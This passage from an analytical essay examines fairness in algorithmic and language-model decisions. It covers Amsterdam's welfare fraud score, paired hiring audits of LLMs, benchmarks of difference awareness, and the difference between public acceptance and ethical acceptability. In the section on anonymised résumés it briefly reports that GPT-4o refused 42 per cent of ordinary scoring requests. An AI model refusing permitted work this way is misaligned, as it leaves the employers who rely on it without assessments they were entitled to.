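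An inconclusive result like Amsterdam's is harder to handle. Groot Wassink required the city to show that the system did not discriminate, and the city could not. No test can strictly prove this for any system, because a small enough bias will always escape detection. But an agency can reasonably be expected to show that any bias is probably below a stated limit. It should have to show this before the system affects anyone, since welfare applicants cannot go to another provider and the agency can test the system silently first. To answer Chen's question, the agency should apply the same limit to its caseworkers and retrain or reorganise them if they exceed it.

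Some critics would not accept a system even if it passed testing. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms and stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A system can therefore be unlawful because it intrudes too far into people's private lives, even if it treats all groups alike.

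De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A wrong flag would then do much less harm, but only if the agency keeps to that purpose. The Dutch benefits office Dienst Toeslagen uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay childcare benefit, so it can offer them personal help. In May 2025 the national audit court warned that staff who look for abuse could read the notes from conversations with these parents. The office was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

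Evidence of unfairness leads to change only if someone has a duty to act on it. At UWV, another Dutch benefits agency, an internal analysis found that the fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the agency's board received the analysis in December. The minister called for a thorough investigation the following October, when journalists made the findings public.

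## Testing equity in language models

Amsterdam could measure Smart Check's fairness because the system made one kind of decision about one population. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, might rank applicants for a hospital job in Ohio, help one of them write her covering letter, and tell a tenant in Lagos how to contest an eviction. These people do not form a population with a base rate, and only the ranking leads to a decision that an auditor could count. A mistake in the ranking excludes a capable applicant, while a mistake in the advice might omit a deadline, so the developer has no single error rate to equalise.

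### How far the impossibility argument reaches

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that rigorous fairness is intractable for general-purpose models, even on a single measure, and that better testing methods would not change this.

The simplest approach is to hide sensitive information from the system. A lender can delete the gender column from a spreadsheet, but a language model learns from ordinary text, which is full of such information. Models can guess people's age, location and gender from their Reddit profiles. Removing the information also damages the text. If a sentence explains that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting "Portugal" removes the explanation.

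Fairness requirements also conflict between tasks. A loan decision should ignore an applicant's gender, but medical advice may depend on sex or pregnancy. If a developer removed everything that might be sensitive in some use, the model would have little information left for any use. Populations differ too, and Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might be used on.

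Some fairness measures make no sense for language models. In web search, for example, fairness can mean sharing visitors equitably among the sites that supply the information. But a language model that explains how to roast coffee beans may draw on dozens of sites and send visitors to none of them.

This is a good argument against any developer who advertises a model as fair in general. It is not a proof, since Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically. The theorem about populations sets a standard that scoring systems also fail. A benefits office checks its scoring system on its own claimants and has no reason to reject it just because it would be unfair elsewhere.

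The argument is much weaker when the model is used for a single task. Suppose the Ohio hospital uses it only to decide which applicants for clerical jobs get a phone interview. There is now a population (the applicants), a decision (interview or not) and a definition of error. The hospital can measure fairness on these applicants whatever the model was trained on. Anthis and colleagues' objection that a model trained on a mass of text has no identifiable target population is therefore true of the training but not of this use. The hospital can count interviews by group straight away. Error rates are harder to measure because it learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, much as a benefits office learns the truth only about the claims it checks.

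The warning that the result will not transfer still holds. If the hospital rewrites its job advertisement, changes its instructions to the model or switches to a newer version, it has to test again. The developer cannot do all the testing because it cannot foresee every use. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations tied to particular uses, and want developers to share information about how people use their models so that outsiders can design realistic tests.

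### A paired audit, step by step

Researchers have tested language models most thoroughly in hiring, partly because they could borrow the paired audit from labour economics. The researcher submits two cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership and compares the decisions. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and applicants with distinctively White names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

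In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on hiring decisions. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers submitted each candidate separately, instructing the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They set the models to give their most probable answer so that random variation would not obscure the effect of the name. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs.

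In most pairs, both candidates get the same answer. The gap depends only on the pairs in which they do not:

gap = (pairs with "yes" for the White-coded name only − pairs with "yes" for the Black-coded name only) / all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, this is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names. If names made no difference on average, about 698 of the 1,396 split pairs would fall on each side, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The four pairs for each advertisement are not independent, but the result also held in an analysis that allowed for this.

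None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The table shows six of the 14 models, and its last column was calculated from the published counts.

| Model | "Yes" for White-coded name only | "Yes" for Black-coded name only | Gap (points) | Pairs with different answers |
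|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

The last column shows that a model with a small gap can still be sensitive to names. Changing the name changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer more often than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out, leaving almost no gap. Gemma-4-31B has a clear gap in favour of Black-coded names, yet its answer depended least on the name. Even when the changes cancel out on average, an applicant who loses an interview because of her name is still harmed. Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with race, since a model near the border between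 "yes" and "no" might react to any change in the text. Comparing pairs of White-coded names would show how often that happens, but the audit did not include this test.

The gender results, from 13 models tested on 48,048 pairs each, follow a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

How much a gap in points matters also depends on the share of candidates a model accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 per cent, so its gap of 2.12 points hardly affects the ratio of callback rates, but it rejected Black-coded candidates about a quarter more often. Claude 3 Haiku, which had the gap of 5.80 points, accepted only 25 per cent. That implies callback rates of about 22 per cent for men and 28 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths rule's limit of 0.8.

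The audit's simplicity limits what can be concluded from it about real hiring. The advertisements contained only the employer, job title, place and date, so the models could not compare a candidate with the requirements of the job. A one-word answer leaves no room to weigh evidence, and for the newer OpenAI models the researchers switched off the reasoning that normally comes before an answer. Reasoning might reduce or enlarge the gaps. The claim that bias reversed between generations also depends on a single model from 2023.

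An older experiment gives some reason to doubt that claim for gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports tests from a 2024 thesis on models including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, both released in 2023. Across all the models tested, women were already 14 per cent more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. Most of the models proposed lower pay for women, but the average difference across industries was less than 3 cents in the dollar. An audit of only hiring or only pay would have missed the opposite bias in the other.

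### Asking a model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Gerszberg and colleagues added a line to the prompt about diversity, equity and inclusion that asked for fair and unbiased evaluation, and separately asked the models to give reasons. Neither reliably reduced the differences in how the models treated men and women. Asking for reasons also made the models less likely to hire candidates of either sex, by as much as 40 per cent.

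*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit in Japan, reached a similar result with a more direct instruction. It gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names, and asked for scores from 1 to 10. Résumés scored about 0.16 points higher on average under female names. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name, made no significant difference overall. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was significant only after this instruction was added.

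Deleting the names removed nearly all of the difference. This was almost inevitable, because the male and female versions of each résumé became identical. Real résumés contain other clues, such as hobbies, and Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which these introduced bias even without names. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused 42 per cent of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name, so an employer who relied on it would have had no assessment of many candidates.

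The wording of a job advertisement also affects models' recommendations. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates with identical qualifications. Women scored an average of 6.72 out of 10 for advertisements full of words like "competitive" and "decisive", compared with 7.53 for advertisements that stressed cooperation. Men's scores changed much less.

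For race, they compared advertisements that welcomed under-represented groups with versions that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit":

| Candidate's stated race or ethnicity | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the second wording penalises non-White candidates, whose scores fell furthest. But those scores started higher, and White candidates still had the lowest average. An auditor would find a large preference for Black candidates if they used only the inclusive advertisements, but almost none if they used only the others.

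It is unclear what a fair result would be. The models were rating how well a job suited a person, and an advertisement for people who "mirror our long-standing enterprise culture" may be a sign that a Black employee would have a hard time there. A lower score could protect her from a bad employer or keep her from a good job. Equal scores would satisfy formal equality without resolving whether a lower score would help or harm her.

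### From recommendation to decision

Having a person make the final decision, as employers often say they do, protects applicants only if that person is willing to disagree with the model. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), in which 528 people screened résumés using simulated AI recommendations that favoured some races over others. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. Employers should not assume that their staff will filter out a model's bias. They can check by giving recruiters some recommendations they know to be biased and recording how often the recruiters object.

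A case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many large employers, may help settle who is responsible for such tools. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to a Reuters report that Gao and colleagues cite. They describe the case as the first of its kind to target algorithmic hiring decisions broadly. The ruling was not a finding that the software had discriminated.

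In a dispute like this, a paired audit can show whether a name changes the software's answer, but not how many real applicants from each group the software rejected, or why. Gao and colleagues also kept age the same within each pair, so their results are irrelevant to a claim by older workers.

### Why a null gap is not equity

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen applicants for a clerk's job, and the model passes a paired audit because its answer never changes with the applicant's name. Maria has a three-year gap in employment because she was looking after her father. The model rejects everyone with such a gap, so it would also have rejected Mario. This is formal equality, but whether it is equitable depends on whether the gap is a good reason to reject someone for the job and whether women are more likely to have one. The audit does not test either point, because its paired candidates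 differ only in name. To find the problem, the hospital would have to vary the employment gap or track the outcomes of its real applicants.

The reversed gaps in the newer models also fall short of equity. A model that favours Black-coded names gives the same advantage to a surgeon's son as to someone who left school to support his family, because it responds to the name and not to hardship. Some people might defend such a preference as a counterweight to discrimination by other employers, but they would have to argue for it openly as a policy and decide how large it should be. Gao and colleagues regard a systematic preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

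Equity requires treating people differently when the difference matters, which a paired audit would count as a fault. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a test of whether language models can do this. They reviewed 37 existing fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. One question is whether a clothing shop that forbids headwear may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap or a hijab. US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the shop may refuse only the cap. Four of the sets cover facts such as this one, and the other four cover values. One values question is who should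 avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party, and a matching question replaces the war bonnet with a tiara.

Two scores summarise the answers:

DiffAware = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

The DiffAware and CtxtAware scores have to be read together. A model that always treats groups the same gets 0 on DiffAware. One that always picks the disadvantaged group could get a perfect 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware, because half its distinctions would be wrong.

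Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored 0.95 or more on older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either of the new scores. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. When the researchers told three of the larger models to be unbiased, DiffAware fell in nearly every case. Some models stopped giving correct facts. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation said, once given the instruction, that neither sex was. Instructions that asked for equity raised DiffAware on the questions about values but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to make distinctions where they should not.

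This partly explains why a single instruction is a poor remedy. "Be unbiased" pushes the model towards identical treatment and "be equitable" towards different treatment, but neither helps it determine which the case requires.

### Who decided the right answers

Census figures and court decisions can settle many of the factual questions. For the questions about values, Wang and colleagues chose the answers themselves and explain how. In the set on affirmative action, the right answer is to make more effort to recruit a minority group if the job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage and the group's share of those jobs is less than three-quarters of its share of the workforce. For low-paid jobs in which neither group is notably under-represented, the right answer is that no extra effort is needed. In the set on cultural appropriation, the right answer is for a conference that wants a paid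 speaker on personal experience of yoga's religious side to choose the Hindu applicant over an equally experienced Christian one.

Someone who opposes affirmative action would disagree with many of the "right" answers in the first set. A high score on that set means that a model's answers match those of a particular group of American researchers on when history justifies different treatment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that users pick the sets whose values suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. A public agency that wanted to use the test would need to set its own answers and give reasons that the people affected could examine.

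The questions also allow shortcuts. The affirmative action questions that call for a distinction are all about well-paid jobs, so a model could do well by recognising prestige without knowing who holds those jobs. In one of the sets on stereotypes, the questions that call for a distinction use offensive remarks and the others use harmless biographical sentences, so a model can tell them apart with little understanding of groups.

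### Separating two questions

A model might fail this test because it cannot recognise relevant differences, or because it recognises them but still treats the groups equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, favour the second explanation. They asked ten models to decide first whether group membership mattered in the case, and then to choose an answer. To guide the first decision, the instructions included Rawls's principles of equal liberty and of benefit to the least advantaged.

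The two-step method was compared with four one-step methods on the four sets about values. It had the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set, even though one of the one-step methods gave the models worked examples from the same set.

However, DiffAware counts only the questions that call for a distinction, so a model can raise its score by making distinctions everywhere. This is largely what happened on affirmative action. In the first step, seven of the ten models decided that group membership mattered in more than 97 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.6-Luna did so in 96.7 per cent, when the correct figure was 50. Eight of the ten got between 49 and 55 per cent of all their answers right, while a model that always chose the under-represented group would get 50 per cent.

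The published results for all questions show that the two-step method helped mostly on the less contested ones. Compared with simply asking the question, it improved accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations on the two sets about stereotypes, but in only nine of 20 on affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

Zhang and colleagues then supplied the first-step decision themselves. On affirmative action and cultural appropriation, giving the models the correct decision raised accuracy sharply. GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy on affirmative action rose from 52 to 86 per cent. That model evidently had trouble judging that a difference mattered, but could act on that judgement once it was supplied. On the sets about stereotypes, supplying the wrong decision often had little effect, so the improvement there cannot have come simply from a better answer to the first question.

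The researchers also used the affirmative action questions to examine the neurons, or small computing units, in seven of the smaller models. They ran each question once with the label "difference" and once with "liberty", and noted which neurons changed most. Switching off 100 of the neurons associated with "difference" in each layer reduced correct distinctions by an average of 14.2 percentage points. Switching off those associated with "liberty" reduced correct equal-treatment answers by 20.4 points. Switching off the same number of neurons at random reduced the two measures by 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively.

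These results support the modest claim that the two sorts of answer depend on partly different components. They are weaker evidence of a general capacity to recognise relevant differences. The researchers identified the neurons by changing a label in the prompt, so the neurons may help the model follow that label rather than judge the case. They also chose the neurons separately for each question and tested only one subject.

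The results also do not establish that models default to equal treatment. When Zhang and colleagues asked a question in the ordinary way, the equal-treatment neurons were usually the more active ones, but the answers did not always match. When asked directly about affirmative action, Qwen2.5-7B tended to make distinctions whether or not the test called for them. It made 87 per cent of the distinctions required, but gave the equal-treatment answer in only about 15 per cent of the cases that required it.

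### What training may have to do with it

Post-training could plausibly produce both the reversed gaps in hiring and the reluctance to make distinctions. People who rate a model's answers will mark down those that treat a group badly. Answers that treat everyone the same are usually safe, and cases like the hijab are rare, so the model may learn a rule of equal treatment without its exceptions. If raters also object more strongly to answers that harm women or minorities than to answers that harm men or White people, training could lead the model to favor women and minorities in hiring. Written principles could have similar effects. One of the instructions that lowered DiffAware in Wang and colleagues' experiment was to choose the most "unbiased and objective" response, which they adapted from a principle Anthropic had published for training.

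However, an instruction in a prompt differs from a principle used in training, and evidence about the effects of training is limited. Gao and colleagues offer training as a hypothesis consistent with their results. Hoffstedde and colleagues note that some heavily trained Western models favoured women more strongly, but say that their design cannot show the cause. Models differ in many other ways, including their size and the text they first learned from. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black-coded names, while its much larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had almost no gap.

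In the only comparison of the same models before and after post-training, Wang and colleagues studied five models and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved both DiffAware and CtxtAware. Part of the improvement may be trivial, because a model that has only learned to continue text is bad at answering multiple-choice questions of any kind. Still, the result is evidence against the view that post-training simply makes models blind to difference.

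A developer could test the explanation directly by training copies of one model on different ratings or principles, then giving each copy the same paired audit and the same questions about difference. None of these studies did this. Outside researchers could run this test on models with public weights, but for most commercial models only the developer has the ratings.

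## Telling acceptance apart from acceptability

People may oppose a system that passes every test described so far, or tolerate for years one that would fail them all. Surveys and sales figures can show whether people accept a technology, but not whether moral reasons justify its use. Researchers often fail to distinguish the two. Moesker, Pesch and Doorn (2024), in *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability*, complain that work on energy technologies lacks precise definitions of either term. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, distinguishes them and counts mere toleration as acceptance.

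All four combinations occur with AI, though people could dispute where some of these examples belong.

| | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | A tool that drafts social workers' notes, used with clients' consent | A score that used medical spending to measure patients' need |
| Rejected | A driverless car that saves as many lives as possible in a crash | Amsterdam's Smart Check, as tested in 2023 |

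According to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low survey warns* (2025), 74 per cent of participants in a public discussion thought the benefits of Magic Notes, the note-drafting tool, outweighed its risks. The moral case for it is also decent, since a social worker who types less has more time for her clients and can correct the draft. That case depends on safeguards such as the consent procedures that Nesta, a British innovation charity, recommended.

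The spending score that American health systems used put Black patients at a disadvantage. Patients had little reason to know the score existed, so hardly any of them could have objected.

The self-driving car is the most debatable case. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) describes a survey in which 76 per cent of participants wanted cars to save the most lives in an unavoidable crash. But when participants rated their willingness to buy such a car from 1 to 100, the median was only 19 if it would sacrifice them, compared with 50 for a car that protected them and their families. Some philosophers would say the participants were right not to want the first car, because they think it wrong to kill a bystander even to save several other people.

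Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed Smart Check, and the city could not rule out that it discriminated.

### Why neither settles the other

People can accept a use of AI because they don't know about it. In a survey reported by the news site DIGIT, three-quarters of UK adults could not name any way the public sector uses AI, so their silence isn't evidence that they approve. People can also accept a use out of habit. Someone who has used a maps app for years may never wonder who keeps the record of her journeys. Others have no choice, such as a benefit claimant who dislikes being scored but cannot apply to a different welfare office.

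Rejection is also unreliable evidence that a system is unacceptable. People may reject a justified system because it is unfamiliar or because, like the car buyers, they want others to bear its burdens. They may also distrust the organisation behind it because of an earlier scandal, which is reasonable even if this system is sound.

Van de Poel, whose values hierarchy helps designers turn values into requirements, agrees that a technology does not become acceptable just because people accept it, and that proving it acceptable does not make anyone accept it. However, he doubts that acceptance is a purely factual notion and acceptability a purely moral one. He suggests that both may be "thick" concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time, as "cruel" does. For example, someone who says that claimants accepted a score, rather than submitted to it, is judging that they had some choice.

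Acceptance and acceptability can also be evidence about each other. If the people who live with a system object to it, they may have noticed a harm that its designers missed. Conversely, Taebi cites research showing that people's acceptance of energy technologies depends partly on whether they think the burdens and the decision-making are fair.

### What acceptance studies miss

Taebi mainly argues that a study of acceptance can record agreement and still miss what is wrong with it. He describes a company that asked communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility". It did not tell them that the plant would enrich uranium or give them a numerical estimate of the risk. It also consulted communities some distance away and overlooked the ones closest to the proposed sites. The communities nominated sites, which a survey might have counted as acceptance.

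A welfare office could do much the same by telling claimants that "software supports our staff" when the software selects whom to investigate, or by surveying the general public instead of claimants.

Even informed agreement can be troubling. Taebi gives the example of a nuclear waste site shared by several countries. Sharing would give them a wider choice of rock formations and leave fewer sites for people to dig into by accident centuries from now, so it would be better for future generations, who can't be asked what they think. But a poor country might agree to host the site because it needed the money, and waste would regularly move from richer countries to poorer ones with every country's consent.

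The people who aren't asked whether they accept an AI system are often bystanders. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, faced a public backlash over privacy, and a study of satisfied wearers would have left out the people they were looking at. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) adds that people are more tolerant of such devices when the wearer has a disability. Bystanders apparently consider the wearer's need, a moral reason that a count of supporters and opponents would not reveal.

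Taebi is just as critical of ethicists, whose analyses of risky technology are mostly conceptual and leave out the people exposed to the risk. He thinks those people have a right to be informed and heard, although society could not function if each of them had a veto. They also hold different values and know things about their own circumstances that experts do not. He cites the philosopher Sabine Roeser, who argues that emotional reactions to risk can help people see what is ethically at stake. The manager of Amsterdam's pilot thought the Participation Council was too emotional about the benefits system. On Roeser's view, the manager should have asked what those emotions were about.

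In *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, Moesker and Pesch (2025) studied three projects that turned used water back into drinking water. They concluded that even ideal participation cannot ensure ethical acceptability if the organisers have defined the problem so narrowly that the definition favours one solution. For instance, if a city asks residents how an algorithm should detect mistakes in benefit claims, they may never get to discuss simplifying the claim form.

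### Wide reflective equilibrium

Taebi proposes combining evidence about what people think with moral theory, using a method that John Rawls developed for moral reasoning in general. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as adjusting judgements and principles in light of each other.

Reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgements, which people make when they know enough about the case, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. They then look for general principles that fit and explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they can revise either. Rawls treated even his conviction that racial discrimination is unjust as only provisionally fixed. In a narrow equilibrium, people only make their initial views more consistent. In a wide one, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against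 them, and relevant knowledge from fields such as psychology and economics.

Taebi arranges the parts in three levels. Considered judgements about the technology are at the bottom, where studies of acceptance contribute. The principles that will govern the technology are in the middle, and moral theory is at the top. People revise all three until they fit together as well as possible.

Suppose a local council wants to use a note-drafting tool on home visits to elderly people, and interviews the people involved. Most clients don't mind the recording. Several relatives are annoyed that the tool recorded them when they had only come in to make tea. A few clients say that no machine should ever write about them.

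The council's first principle is that it may record a visit if the client agrees. This fits the clients' judgements but not the relatives', so the council changes it to require agreement from everyone in the room. The council then turns to moral theory and finds a problem with autonomy. Agreement means little if a client fears she will lose some of her care by refusing, and a client who depends on the social worker's assessment may well fear that. The council therefore adds that staff must offer to take notes by hand and that refusing must not affect anyone's care.

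The judgement that no machine should write about clients now needs reconsidering, because the same clients accept notes that a tired social worker types from memory in the evening, which also contain mistakes. Talking it through, some of them may realise that their real concern is that they never see what the council has written. They could then drop the general objection in return for a right to read and correct the notes.

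Clients who were happy at the start may doubt that judgement when they consider equity. If the tool often mishears people with strong accents or slurred speech, treating all clients identically would leave those people with the worst records. The council could respond by testing the tool on such voices and giving staff extra time to check those clients' notes. Clients who learn about the problem may want this too, even if the tool understands them perfectly.

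The people involved have thought about the resulting terms and can revise them, which brings the terms close to social acceptability rather than mere acceptance. Some clients may still object. Taebi admits that full agreement may be impossible, but expects the method at least to show what people disagree about.

One weak point is the requirement that people have nothing to gain or lose. Clients do, and excluding them for that reason would defeat the purpose. For nuclear waste, Taebi suggests asking everybody to answer as if the site would be in their own area. A council could similarly ask its managers to judge the tool as if it were recording visits to their own parents.

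Savulescu and colleagues adapted the method for whole populations. They start with public preferences, discard those that seem to result from bias or from the wording of a question, and compare the rest with several moral theories. They applied this to a study that collected more than 40 million data points on whom driverless cars should spare. People preferred to spare women over men, but utilitarian, Kantian and contractualist theories all give reasons to ignore sex, so policymakers should disregard that preference however popular it is. The preference for saving more lives has more support, from both utilitarians and contractualists. The theories disagree about age. Utilitarians would normally spare the young, while a German government ethics commission that took a Kantian approach prohibited any distinction by age. Savulescu and colleagues offer no ready method for resolving such disagreements.

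Their version also gives up part of the original method, because the theories don't change in response to what the public thinks. Much then depends on who chooses the theories. Neither version rules out people settling on a coherent set of prejudices. Knight notes that a person can be able, free and willing to judge well and still be confident in a gross mistake.

Van de Poel also uses wide reflective equilibrium, but relates acceptance and acceptability differently. As Taebi explains, van de Poel thinks of acceptance as an equilibrium in which people fit their principles to the judgements they already have. Acceptability includes acceptance but also requires people to examine those judgements critically. Taebi keeps the two separate and looks for principles that connect them. The practical consequences are much the same, since on either view a council that never spoke to its clients would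 not have finished its moral assessment.

### Resistance as an obstacle

Van de Poel objects to the common habit of treating public acceptance as a constraint that developers have to overcome. Taebi found an extreme case, a proposal to use marketing methods to "maximize the likelihood of a successful introduction". Those who think this way stop asking why the public rejects a technology and ask only how to get people to accept it.

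Batel (2020), in *Research on the social acceptance of renewable energy technologies*, recounts how early researchers often attributed local opposition to wind farms to "not in my backyard" attitudes, by which they meant that opponents were selfish, ignorant or irrational. Later studies found better explanations. Some people were protecting a place they were attached to, and others would accept a wind farm if it met certain conditions. More recent critics question whether anyone should try to reduce opposition at all.

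Discussion of AI has some of the same tendencies. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* calls it a serious problem that many people see AI as a risk and that lack of trust hinders adoption. In *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership*, the institute argues that individual countries cannot stop the transition to AI. If so, the public can influence only how it happens. The institute does say the benefits depend on careful design, and there is nothing wrong with giving people accurate information about a useful system. But an organisation that has decided to go ahead has little reason to find out whether its critics are right. Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it's AI's biggest problem* argues that some distrust is a rational response to organisations that have used automation to keep people at a distance.

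### Three older models

This way of thinking comes partly from the models that researchers and companies have used to study acceptance. The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, uses two beliefs to predict whether people will use software. They are the belief that it would help them do their job better (perceived usefulness) and the belief that using it would take little effort (perceived ease of use). Ease of use also makes software seem more useful. The model suits an employer who wants to know whether staff will use a new email program.

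This model of user acceptance is a poor fit for a welfare score, because the users are officials rather than the people being scored. The model would correctly predict that officials will use a score they find useful and easy to read, even if it sends investigators to the wrong homes. Tabourdeau and Grange (2020), in *From User Acceptance to Social Acceptance*, found that four decades of such research had focused on individual users and paid little attention to the social setting. *Towards a Better Understanding of Social Acceptability* (2021) adds that the model is too rigid to capture how social situations vary. For example, someone might like having a voice assistant in the kitchen but be embarrassed by it on a train.

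*Social acceptance of renewable energy innovation* (Wüstenhagen, Wolsink and Bürer, 2007) divides acceptance into three kinds. Socio-political acceptance is general support for a technology and the policies behind it among the public, policymakers and other influential groups. Community acceptance is acceptance of a specific project by the people it affects locally. Market acceptance covers consumers, investors and the companies that have to adopt the technology. Wind Energy The Facts' *Social Acceptance of Wind Energy and Wind Farms* reports that about 80 per cent of EU citizens supported wind power in general, but particular wind farms still faced difficulties.

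This division is useful for AI because a government can have broad support for AI in public services and still face opposition from the claimants on whom it tests a particular system. It also explains how the driverless cars could have general support but little market acceptance. However, the people a hiring tool rejects live in many different places and have probably never met, so they are a much less obvious community than the neighbours of a wind farm. The division also sorts only kinds of acceptance, and a system could have all three and still be unjust.

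Mining companies began talking about a "social licence" in the late 1990s. A mine might have every legal permit and still have to close if local people blocked the road, so companies came to see continuing local approval as a second, unwritten licence. The term has since spread to AI, for example in techUK's *Technology companies need to do more to build their social licence* (2026). A social licence has an advantage over a one-off survey because the community can withdraw its approval at any time.

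Nobody issues this social licence, so it is hard to say who has granted it or on what terms. A company may also be tempted to buy it, and Taebi cites a warning that compensation can become a bribe. The bigger problem for AI is that the idea works best where communities can cause disruption. Villagers can block a road to a mine, but welfare claimants have no comparable way to stop a scoring system. A company that worries only about losing its licence will therefore listen most to the people who can do it the most damage.

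### A test for deployers

Van de Poel also set out when it is acceptable to introduce a technology whose effects are not yet well known. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats this as an experiment on society and adapts 16 conditions from the ethics of medical research. Individual consent is usually impossible, so he requires instead that people are informed, that a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment, and that those affected can influence it and withdraw from it. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (2023) applies his framework to AI at work.

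A deployer can cover much of the same ground with five questions.

| Question | An answer that should worry the deployer |
|---|---|
| Who was asked? | Staff and the general public, but nobody the system scores or records |
| What did they know? | That "AI" was involved, but not what it decides or how often it is wrong |
| Could they refuse? | Yes, if they gave up the job, benefit or treatment |
| Who bears the burdens? | People who get none of the benefits, or who are already badly off |
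| What would change the judgement? | Nothing that anyone has written down |

Smart Check's record on these questions is mixed. The city consulted representatives of benefit recipients, who knew enough to object in detail, but it went ahead against their advice. Applicants could not realistically refuse, because they needed the money. Wrong flags burdened people who were already poor. The city did better than most on the last question, since it stopped the pilot when the evidence fell short.

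A system can still be acceptable despite a bad answer to one question. Van de Poel presents his conditions as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and accepts that stronger moral reasons can override them. A tax office, for example, cannot let people opt out of checks, so it would need better answers to the other questions, including approval by an elected body and extra protection for the people a mistake would hurt most.

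The last question is the easiest to postpone, but it becomes harder to act on with time. David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is new, before they know its effects, but that by the time they know them, it is often too entrenched to change. In response, Van de Poel proposes introducing a technology in small, reversible steps. The council with the note-drafting tool could start with one team for three months and keep its old way of taking notes. Before the first visit, it would write down how many serious errors or client refusals would end the trial.

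## Finding out what people accept and why

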